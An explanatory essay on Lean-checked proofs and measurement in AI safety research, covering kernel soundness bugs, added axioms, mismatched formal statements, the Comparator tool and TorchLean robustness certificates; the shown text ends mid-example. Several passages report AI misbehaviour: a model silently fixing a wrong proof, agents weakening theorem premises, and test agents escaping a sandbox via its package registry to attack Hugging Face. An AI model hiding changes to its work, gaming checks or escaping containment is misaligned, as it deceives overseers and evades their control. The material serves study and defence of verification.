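# Machine-checked proofs and empirical measurement in AI safety research

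## What a checked proof says and what a measurement adds

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, in enough detail for a computer program to verify every step. Mathematicians use such proofs for arguments too long for a referee to check reliably, and engineers use them for software that must not fail. Since at least 2017, researchers have also applied them to machine learning. They have proved theorems about how far a network's output can move when its input changes, whether training converges, and what a given architecture can compute. Each theorem is about an object defined in the formal language, not a model running on a server, and only measurement, computation or argument can connect the two.

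AI safety researchers want proofs because testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that formal verification can give guarantees under all conditions and so remove whole classes of vulnerability, whereas testing and patching remove single instances. Its examples include confining an AI agent to approved systems and limiting what data can leave them. But according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), verification scales badly and often cannot handle "semantic" properties, since these usually have no formula. (Whether an answer is misleading would be one such property.) *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the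 behaviour of frontier systems. A proof covers every case of the system it defines, but researchers still have to measure the real model to find out whether it meets the proof's assumptions.

### Proof assistants

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The number of steps makes this a job for software, and the software is called a proof assistant. Isabelle, Coq (which became Rocq in 2025) and Lean are three of them. Here is a short theorem in Lean:

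```lean
import Mathlib

theorem relu_keeps (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x) : max x 0 = x := by
  exact max_eq_left h
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, which supplies the real numbers ℝ and the function max. According to Hales, the library contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate mathematics.

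The next line starts with the theorem's name. Then `(x : ℝ)` lets x be any real number, and `(h : 0 ≤ x)` is the premise that x is zero or more, labeled h. A premise is a condition that the theorem assumes and does not prove. The conclusion, after the colon, is that the larger of x and 0 is x itself. Everything before `:=` is the formal statement. The word `by` opens the proof on the last line, which applies a single Mathlib lemma (if b ≤ a, then the larger of a and b is a) to h.

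Applying this theorem to a number from a real computation requires checking its premise, that the number is not negative. This check is trivial, but checking a premise about a trained network is not.

Premises of this kind also appear in theorems about ordinary software. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, presented a theorem that compressing and then decompressing data with a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, returns the original. Its premise is that the data are smaller than one gigabyte (1024³ bytes). The theorem covers all files below that size, which no test suite could try, but it does not apply to larger ones.

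Lean treats a statement and its proof separately. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to read such claims, gives an example of two lines of code that appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The statement still compiles, although no proof of it could.

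Lean's kernel makes the final decision to accept or reject a proof. Lean expands a line such as `exact max_eq_left h` into a fully explicit proof, and the kernel checks that proof against the rules of the logic. The developers keep the kernel small. As the online guide *What is the kernel?* explains, the programs that search for proofs can then be arbitrarily complicated, because a bug in the search does no harm if the kernel checks the result. Rocq has the same design. Outsiders can also write their own checkers for exported proofs, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counted 36 such checkers in one public collection.

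This division of labour has become more important now that language models write formal proofs. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 human work-years. Anthropic's system generated 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody will read 13 million lines, but the kernel can check them by the same rules it applies to a human's proof.

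An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms. Users may add more, but a false axiom can make false statements provable. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's official manual, adds a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it. Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which stands in for an unwritten proof. Abramov (2025), in *The Math Is Haunted*, calls it a universal proof because it closes any goal. For example, deleting the premise h from the theorem above makes the statement false (for x = −1, the larger of x and 0 is 0). With `sorry` in the last line, Lean would still accept the file, with a warning.

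The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and an unfinished proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`. Papers therefore often report that their theorems contain no `sorry` and rest on the three standard axioms. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) is one example. A list with only those axioms shows that the formal statement has a proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats what the statement means as a separate question, and the check can miss several kinds of fault.

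An assumption about a trained model can enter a formal development as a premise or as an added axiom. Much the same conclusions follow either way, but a premise is easier to notice because it appears in the theorem's statement, whereas an axiom shows up only when someone prints the list of axioms the proof depends on.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer first forms weighted sums of its inputs,

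zᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ,

where the W's and b's are weights. This is also how George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, a framework for neural networks inside Lean, define a linear layer. The network then applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), the function in the Lean theorem above, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Without some such function in between, a stack of layers would collapse into a single layer of weighted sums.

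Training sets a network's weights. The developer chooses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight, and each training step moves every weight slightly against its slope. A network with one weight, f(x) = wx, might be trained on one example, where the input 1 should give 2. With squared error, the loss is (w − 2)². At w = 0, the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. A step of 0.2 times the slope raises w to 0.8 and lowers the loss to 1.44. Another step raises w to 1.28 and lowers the loss to about 0.52. Large models train by the same principle with billions of weights.

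The training procedure lowers the network's loss on the training examples but puts no limit on what the network does with other inputs. A developer who wants such a limit has to compute it from the finished weights.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to compute one is interval bound propagation, which works out, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network over a whole set of inputs. Suppose a small network has two inputs and computes

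y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.2),

and suppose x₁ lies somewhere in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. To find the smallest possible x₁ − x₂, take the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂, which gives 0.1. The general rule, which Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, write out for any layer, is that a lower limit uses the low end of an input with a positive weight and the high end of an input with a negative one. ReLU never decreases, so it can simply be applied to both ends.

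| Quantity | Interval computed | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0.1, 0.5] | [0.1, 0.5] |
| x₂ − x₁ + 0.2 | [−0.3, 0.1] | [−0.3, 0.1] |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + 0.2) | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |
| y | [0.1, 0.6] | [0.2, 0.5] |

Every interval except the one in the last line is exact. Let d = x₁ − x₂. When d is at most 0.2, the two terms are d and 0.2 − d, so y is 0.2. When d is larger, the second term is 0 and y equals d, which goes up to 0.5. The true range of y is therefore [0.2, 0.5]. The interval method gives a lower limit of 0.1 because it adds the two terms as if they could vary independently. To reach that limit, d would have to be 0.1 in one term and at least 0.2 in the other. *InTAct* (2025) gives a simpler example of the same problem. For x in [0, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

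So interval bound propagation is sound, because the true range always lies inside the computed one, but it is not tight, because the computed range can be wider than the true one. TorchLean requires soundness of each operation separately. If an operation's inputs lie in their intervals, its output must lie in the interval computed for it. Soundness for the whole network follows by going through the operations in order. The looseness means that some true claims can't be proved. For example, y is always at least 0.15, but interval bound propagation guarantees only that it is at least 0.1. A verifier that uses this method has to return "unknown" for the 0.15 claim, which does not mean that the claim is false.

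Tighter methods keep track of how the terms depend on each other. One family bounds each ReLU above and below with sloped straight lines. In the example, the first ReLU always receives a positive number, so its output is exactly d. The second receives z = 0.2 − d, and ReLU(z) is never less than z. Adding the two gives y ≥ d + (0.2 − d) = 0.2, which proves the claim. The choice of line matters because the flat line ReLU(z) ≥ 0 is also valid but gives only y ≥ d ≥ 0.1, no better than before. α-CROWN, which Le and colleagues extend, searches for good slopes by following gradients, much as training does for weights. On 30 benchmark problems about networks that classify handwritten digits, George and colleagues could prove none with intervals and six with sloped lines, though the networks may still be safe in the unproved cases.

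All these figures are certified bounds, guaranteed for every input in the stated set. Trying inputs gives something else. A hundred random points in the example would typically produce a largest y of about 0.47, a little short of the true 0.5, whereas the certified upper limit from intervals is 0.6. Sampling approaches the worst case from inside and certification from outside. Le and colleagues report both for a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. In tests on real transmitters the worst error was 0.082, against a certified bound of 0.128. If the conditions of those tests fell within the set that the bound covers, the true worst case lies somewhere between the two figures. (The arithmetic above is exact. Computers round, and that opens a gap of its own.)

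### Ways of joining proof and measurement

The most direct way to combine proof and measurement is to certify one trained network. An untrusted program, perhaps running on a graphics card, does the computationally intensive search and outputs its results as data, such as a list of bounds. A much simpler checker then verifies them. The intended theorem in TorchLean is that if the checker accepts certificate C for network G and property Φ, then Φ holds of the function that G computes. Once proved, the theorem applies to any network whose certificate passes. The trained weights enter as plain numbers, so the proof needs no assumptions about training. The result covers only those weights and the stated set of inputs. It also applies to the network as Lean represents it, which may differ from the program that actually runs.

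Other theorems cover a whole class of networks and have premises that must be measured in each particular case. Zhu proved in Lean that, for a certain kind of very wide two-layer network, the squared training error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t/2), where t is training time, with high probability over the random initial weights. The number λ₀ depends on the training inputs. Roughly, it is positive when the network can adjust its answer on each example independently of the others. The theorem assumes that λ₀ is positive and does not prove it for any concrete case. For sets of 16 random inputs, Zhu reports numerical estimates between 0.048 and 0.066 but states that they do not certify that λ₀ is positive. Anyone relying on these estimates can be no more confident in the conclusion than in the estimates, even though Lean has checked the proof. Measurement can also show that a premise is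 false. The theorem requires a minimum width, and counting neurons shows that no network in practical use comes near it.

A third possibility is to test what the theorem predicts. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies how to tell which parts of a prompt a language model's output depends on. An obvious method is to remove a part and see whether the output changes. The paper proves that removing a part can have no effect even though that part decides the output, which happens naturally when the prompt contains another copy of it. The theorem therefore predicts that removal will do badly on prompts with duplicates, and it did. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect separation of used parts from unused ones, removal scored between 54.0 and 68.8, while the paper's own method, which reads the model's internal attention weights, scored at least 99.0.

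Tested predictions support a theorem's relevance more weakly than measured premises do, since a prediction can come true for reasons unrelated to the theorem. A failed prediction is more informative because the kernel has already accepted the proof, so unless the experiment went wrong, some premise or definition does not fit the model. One piece of work can also connect proof and measurement in more than one way. Xu and colleagues promise a limit on how often their tool misses a true dependence, on the premise that new cases resemble the labelled ones they used to set its threshold.

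An observation can also lead to a theorem. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) started from a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, that had learned modular addition. Transformers move information between positions in a text through parallel units called attention heads. It was hard to tell from any single head's output whether a number was odd or even, but the outputs of all the heads together revealed this almost perfectly. The researchers therefore asked whether a single head is limited in principle. They proved that in a simplified one-layer model, one head can represent only functions that compare a weighted sum of the input bits with a threshold, and parity is not such a function. The proof does not rely on the observation, and whether it explains the observation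 depends on how closely the trained transformer resembles the simplified model.

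## What can be wrong when a proof passes the checker

When Lean accepts a theorem, the kernel could still have a bug, the proof could depend on axioms that nobody has proved, or the formal statement could differ from the claim in the paper. All three problems occurred in 2026. The kernel bugs attracted a lot of attention, but mismatched statements were much more common and are the bigger worry for theorems about AI.

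### Bugs in the kernel

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's file contained no `sorry` and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traced the problem to how Lean's kernel handles certain data types.

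Lean users can define types that contain other types built from themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees. The kernel processes such a definition by constructing a simpler auxiliary type. If a parameter appeared in none of the original type's fields, the auxiliary type omitted it and the kernel never checked it. A user could put a meaningless expression in that parameter's place and derive `False`, from which every statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` on July 28, and the developers had a fix an hour after his report.

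The file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did check the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof filled the spot with an expression that this bug let through. The fix for nanoda's bug was about a week old by then, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof.

Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, took this as evidence against independent checking. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote on July 30 that he knew of no case where a separate checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's own kernel. He prefers an older design, which makes "theorem" a protected data type that only the rules of inference can produce. There is then no need to store huge proofs for other programs to recheck. (He acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.)

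Paulson's observation was out of date two days later, when de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, and that nanoda caught all of them. According to the notes for version 4.33.1 from Lean (2026), an OpenAI agent later wrote two exploits for a bug in the kernel's memory of earlier comparisons, and nanoda rejected both. But nanoda accepted a false proof that used a different bug, in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. Independent checkers therefore help, but less than they would if their mistakes were unrelated. The checker lean4lean is less independent than some others because it derives directly from the official kernel. According to Lean's public collection of checkers, it probably shares some of the kernel's bugs, and it did share the one behind the Collatz proof.

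Other faults were in the software around the kernel. On machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a counter could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how a bug in a function for cutting up strings made Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of the theorem as correct. The security firm found the bug while using GPT-5.6 for code review, and version 4.34.0 fixed it.

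Since version 4.35.0, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proven consistent. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that anything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a proof of `False`. This assumes that the set theory is consistent and that Lean's compiler translates con-leche correctly. To reduce the risk of compiler errors, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to affect both languages to go unnoticed. Some circularity remains because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, but a bug in that kernel would hide one in con-leche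 only by an odd coincidence.

All these were programming mistakes. The logic that Lean implements seems more reliable. Hales points to a 1997 paper by Werner that showed how to translate set theory into this kind of logic, and how to translate the logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, proved a closer match. Lean can prove any given statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when the extended set theory can.

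Kernel bugs pose little risk to honest work. An author could trigger the Collatz bug only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. This could change as agents write more proofs under pressure to succeed, but running several up-to-date checkers is an easy precaution.

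### Axioms in the LeJEPA proofs

An author can also openly leave part of a proof unchecked by adding axioms. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) does this for five results about a method of training networks on unlabelled data. Its Lean files contain no `sorry`, but they add several mathematical facts as axioms.

LeJEPA trains a network to give similar outputs for two views of the same thing, such as neighbouring video frames. It also pushes the outputs toward a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because otherwise the network could give the same output for every input. The paper is about when such a network recovers the hidden variables behind its input, such as the joint angles of a robot arm in a picture.

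In the paper's model, the hidden variables form a list z of N independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the second view has

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. Let h be the map from the hidden variables to the network's output. The main theorem assumes that h(z) is also standard Gaussian. It states that the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² is then at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and that h reaches this minimum only if it is a rotation or reflection of z. So a perfectly trained network recovers the hidden variables up to a rotation or reflection.

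The proof splits each output into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with shares w₁, w₂, … of the variance. The correlation between the outputs for the two views is then

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ.

The shares add up to 1 and higher powers of ρ are smaller, so the two sides are equal only when w₁ = 1, that is, when the output is linear.

| Facts entered as axioms | Result that uses them |
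|---|---|
| Properties of Hermite polynomials, including Mehler's formula | The main theorem |
| Two facts linking Gaussian distributions to the most predictable features of the hidden variables | A converse: among the worlds considered, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery |
| The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, Jensen's inequality for the exponential, and the Mazur–Ulam theorem | A second proof of recovery, under stronger assumptions |
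| A bound on the distance from a matrix to a rotation, and a formula for splitting the total error | An error bound for imperfect training |
| Equality of expected costs in the learned and the true coordinates | A theorem about planning |

Some of these axioms matter more than others. Mathlib already has results close to the two inequalities and the Mazur–Ulam theorem, so removing those axioms would mostly be routine software work. Mehler's formula is also classical, but much more of the proof depends on it. It supplies the powers of ρ in the sum above, and the inequality then follows in one line.

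Lean checked a more substantial step in the error bound. Suppose training ends with a loss δ above the minimum, and let W be the variance in the nonlinear parts. Each unit of W raises the loss by at least 2ρ(1 − ρ), so W is at most D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Let ε measure how far the outputs are from being uncorrelated with unit variance. The axioms state that the linear part is within ε + W of a rotation, and that the total error is W plus the square of that distance. Substituting D for W gives the paper's bound, D + (ε + D)².

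The planning theorem is the weakest case. It states that a plan made in the learned coordinates is also the best plan in the true ones if rotating the state does not change the costs. Its axiom already equates the expected costs of the learned trajectory with those of the rotated true one. The Lean proof only drops the rotation, adds up the steps and takes the minimum. This axiom and the two used for the error bound look more like steps of the paper's own argument than standard background, so a reader may not find them in a textbook.

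I would be wrong to treat any of these axioms as doubtful mathematics.

The danger is that an axiom could be written down incorrectly. If the axiom about means left out the condition that the numbers are non-negative, it would be false (for −1 and −1, the arithmetic mean is −1 but the square root of the product is 1), and Lean could then prove anything from it. Klindt and colleagues disclose the axioms in both the main text and the appendix, but someone who read only that the files contain no `sorry` would miss them.

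Even a proof without added axioms would not show whether real data fit the Gaussian model. In artificial worlds built to match the model, with up to 4,096 variables, a linear fit between the hidden variables and the outputs explained over 99.9% of the variance. In pictures of a simulated robot arm moving under a trained controller, the joint angles were far from Gaussian, and their recovery was substantially worse than for Gaussian angles with the same correlation.

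### Formal statements and written arguments

A formal theorem may also differ from the theorem in the paper, and a formal proof may differ from the written proof. These two problems are easy to confuse, as the debate about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result shows. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It published a Lean formalization with the proof.

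In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the Lean code with the written paper. They begin with a toy example, the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The claim now had a formal proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

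The differences in the Navier–Stokes code are subtler. One lemma bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation. The written version needs m + 4 derivatives of the input and the Lean version needs m + 5, which makes the Lean result weaker. This is because the paper controls an infinite sum over frequencies k with terms that shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)³, whereas the Lean proof uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. Elsewhere, the paper bounds a pressure term using a single quantity, but the closest Lean result also involves a second quantity, and the written bound cannot be recovered from it.

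Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but deny that it validates the written argument, which they think needs the same peer review as any other. They do not claim that the argument is wrong. Their position seems right, though their statement that the process "may offer no confidence" in a written proof is too pessimistic here. A formal proof that needs one extra derivative in a lemma about smooth functions gives little reason to suspect the original lemma, even if it does not confirm it. Someone who wants to know whether blow-up occurs needs only the final theorem, but someone who wants to reuse the lemma has to check it separately.

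They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem (telling whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve. This result is about methods that would work for every text, so it doesn't rule out comparing two particular lemmas. GPT-6 Astra found the mismatch in derivatives in under four minutes when they asked about it.

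On his blog Xena, Kevin Buzzard proposes four questions for any Lean repository: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel accepts the proof. None of them covers whether the formal proof follows the written one, so his tests establish the theorem but don't address the concern of Bastounis and colleagues. Hales's reassurance about the logic doesn't help with a wrong statement, because a wrong statement translates into set theory just as well as a right one.

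Buzzard applied his first question to the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, he found about 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) points out that OpenAI's catalogue of formalizations records its own review status as unchecked.

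Checking a statement can be a lot of work. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Understanding the statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof. This is reasonable for a classification, because a mistake in the list would probably make the theorem false. But a proof is poor evidence that a statement is strong enough, since weaker statements are easier to prove.

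*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026), which presents a scheme for grading Lean proofs, gives the example of the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, which holds for all non-negative a and b. If an AI agent changes the premises to a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1, Lean will still accept a proof, but the theorem no longer covers numbers below 1. Lean's conventions can also make a statement true for an unintended reason. Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so in Lean the inequality also holds for a = 10 and b = −1, where it reads 0 ≤ 4.5.

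### What Comparator checks

Lean's developers recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs whose author might be dishonest. It needs two files. Somebody the reader trusts writes a challenge file, with the definitions and the theorem but `sorry` in place of the proof. The author of the proof supplies a solution file. Comparator then works as follows:

1. It builds both files and exports the results, so that code in the solution file does not run in the same process as the kernel.
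2. It checks that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every definition that the statement uses.
3. It finds all the axioms behind the proof and rejects any that are not on a permitted list.
4. It replays the exported proof through the kernel, and can also run another checker.

*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a set of demonstrations by the pseudonymous author Sonny, shows what these steps are for. All seven of its small files build, and five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms exposes two of the tricks, and replaying the proof exposes another. Three more rely on misleading definitions and pass every kernel, including nanoda. Comparator should catch those, but only if the challenge file has the right definitions.

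Running the kernel separately also protects against some soundness bugs. Patrick Hulin found one such bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026), it required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect Comparator. The Collatz bug did affect Comparator, according to the notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026). The online version of Comparator now runs nanoda by default.

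Comparator leaves the challenge file to human judgement. For the LeJEPA results, someone would have to add each extra axiom to the permitted list and decide whether to believe it. For Navier–Stokes, the tool would compare the final theorems and ignore differences between lemmas. For a theorem about a neural network, it cannot check whether the network in the challenge file behaves like the one a company runs.

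An incident from July 2026 shows how much this could matter for safety. Agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through its package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had tested the environment beforehand. Kang and Kim argue that even a proof that no exploit exists would shift the risk elsewhere rather than remove it completely. One obvious place is the definitions. If a challenge file had described the environment without its registry, Comparator could have accepted a flawless proof that no agent could escape.

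### Auditing proofs that AI systems write

Now that AI systems write most formalizations, a proof that once took people years may take days. For example, an AI agent found and formalized Viswanathan and colleagues' theorems about attention heads. De Moura mentions one repository with more than 50 million lines of Lean and proposals for libraries of over a billion, which is more than current external checkers can handle.

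Mickus and Petkevičius point out that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, nobody needs to audit the lemmas inside it, even if they look strange. A reader has to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on. For the classification of finite simple groups, that means 5,600 lines out of more than 250,000. The reader must know both Lean and the subject, though, and hiring such people is no cheaper than before.

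The few audits so far suggest that auditing is worthwhile. Mickus and Petkevičius examined a campaign to formalize faster methods of multiplying large integers. Five of its ten projects had the status "Proved", but only three of those established the full claim. The other two covered only particular constants or finite tables. In a separate session, an AI model working on an open problem produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted but that did nothing to settle the problem, so the number of checked theorems is a poor measure of progress.

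Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a similar audit, which applied Buzzard's four questions to the 26 Lean files behind a website's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now listed an extra standard axiom, although nobody had changed them. The new version had found a different proof of a supporting fact. The extra axiom is harmless, but its appearance means an audit should record which version of Lean it used.

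Formalization can also uncover mistakes in written mathematics, as it did with an edge case in a proof about the loss landscapes of neural networks, but only if someone notices where the formal version had to depart from the original. An AI system can hide a mistake by repairing the argument without saying so, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial.

AI systems can do some of the work of comparing formal statements with the originals, but not yet reliably. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which models judged whether Lean code had formalized a given result. When Gemini 3.8 Flash answered yes, it was wrong 17.9% of the time, because the formal statement was weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol never made that mistake, but it recognized only 52.4% of the results that the code had formalized. A model this cautious could clear about half of the correct statements and leave the rest for people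 to check.

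## Robustness certificates for trained networks in TorchLean

A theorem about a network defined in Lean is useful only if the network that runs is the same one. George and colleagues built TorchLean to address this problem. Developers usually write and train a network in PyTorch, a Python library, then export it to a file in an exchange format such as ONNX and give the file to a verifier. The exported network can differ from the original program, so a property the verifier proves about the file can be false of the program. Some exporters run the program once and record its operations, so if the program branches on its input, the file contains only the branch taken in that run. ONNX also revises its operators, so the meaning of a file depends on the version it declares.

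George and colleagues cite several surveys of bugs in deep learning software, where many failures had mundane causes such as wrong array shapes, padding, masks or preprocessing. Suppose a network scores ten images against ten classes, giving a table with a row for each image and a column for each class, and the program should add a fixed correction for each class to that class's column. If it adds the corrections to the rows instead, the shapes still match and the program runs without an error, but the scores are wrong. A verifier that works from the intended formula would then certify a different network from the one the program runs.

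### One graph for running and proving

TorchLean turns a model into a computation graph, which is a numbered list of operations. The small network from the section on interval bounds needs four:

1. the input (x₁, x₂);
2. a linear layer that gives x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ + 0.2;
3. ReLU applied to both numbers from node 2;
4. a linear layer that adds the two numbers from node 3.

Each node in the graph may use only earlier nodes. A Lean definition assigns a mathematical function to every type of operation, so the graph defines exactly one function, which can be computed by evaluating the nodes in order. The numbers can be exact reals in a proof, floating-point numbers in a run, or intervals in a bound computation. TorchLean also computes gradients by going through this graph backwards. A theorem about node 3 applies to the same node that the program evaluates and the verifier bounds.

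Array shapes are part of the types, so Lean rejects a model whose layers have incompatible shapes. The programmer must also specify how a small array is expanded to match a larger one, the step that goes wrong in the row-and-column example.

The model still has to be translated into a graph. George and colleagues proved that, for a simple class of programs, the graph gives the same output or the same error as the source program. They have no such theorem for arbitrary TorchLean programs. According to the project's main page, *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the checks for models imported from PyTorch cover the imported graph and do not prove that it matches the Python code. The proofs also do not cover code that runs on graphics cards. The gap between what is proved and what runs is therefore smallest for a network written and run entirely in Lean, which is not how companies build networks.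 Both robustness experiments below used weights exported by a Python script, so they crossed the kind of boundary between Python and Lean that TorchLean was designed to remove. For these experiments, TorchLean fixes the meaning of the graph in Lean and leaves the export step as an explicit assumption.

### The checker theorem

TorchLean aims to prove that a property holds of a graph whenever the checker accepts a certificate for it. This theorem would make no assumptions about the solver that produced the certificate, so the solver may contain bugs, use heuristics that nobody understands, or run on unreliable hardware. If the solver produces a bad certificate, the checker should reject it, and the user loses only some computing time.

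The sloped lines that bound a ReLU are an example. When the input z can be negative or positive, the line αz lies on or below ReLU(z) for every slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. The α-CROWN solver uses a lot of computation to find a good slope for each neuron, but the checker only has to confirm that the slope is between 0 and 1. A poorly chosen slope within that range makes the bound looser but still valid.

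A solver may also label a neuron as always active, meaning its output equals its input, or always inactive, meaning its output is 0. The checker compares the label with the interval for the neuron's input. In an example from the *Verification* chapter of TorchLean's guide, the interval is [−1, 2] and the checker rejects both labels. If the interval were [0.3, 2], the checker would accept "active" and use the exact rule that the output equals the input.

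The theorem for interval certificates, documented in TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Proofs.GraphCertSoundness*, has these main premises:

- every node in the graph comes after the nodes it uses;
- the graph contains only supported operations;
- each interval in the certificate is exactly what the interval rule gives for the intervals before it;
- the actual inputs lie within their stated intervals.

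The conclusion is that the true value at every node lies within its interval. The proof goes through the nodes in order.

The theorem covers operations including addition, subtraction, multiplication, linear layers, ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, sine and cosine. It does not cover transformers, because they use softmax to compute attention and softmax is not supported. TorchLean includes a demonstration that computes bounds for a tiny transformer, but its guide advises against treating such output as proof.

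The corresponding theorem for CROWN certificates, in TorchLean's *NN.MLTheory.CROWN.Proofs.GraphCrownCertSoundness*, also assumes that the rule for each operation is sound, so one theorem covers several versions of CROWN. A separate file contains soundness proofs for the α and β rules, operation by operation. Soundness remains an explicit assumption for functions such as the exponential, whose computed values vary between software libraries.

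One of TorchLean's certificate formats requires trust in the solver. Solvers often split the input region into many small boxes, called leaves, and bound the network's output on each. According to TorchLean's *Verification Certificates*, Lean checks that every leaf lies inside the overall region and that its reported lower bound exceeds the required threshold, but does not recompute the bound. The documented checks also do not test whether the leaves cover the whole region, although the paper describes coverage as part of the design. If the region were [0, 1] and a solver returned leaves for only [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], these checks alone would not reveal the gap.

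### How CROWN improves on intervals

To show that a classifier keeps its answer, a verifier has to show that the score of the right class stays above every other score. Intervals handle this badly because they bound each score separately. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and two scores:

s₀ = x + 0.1 and s₁ = ReLU(x − 0.5).

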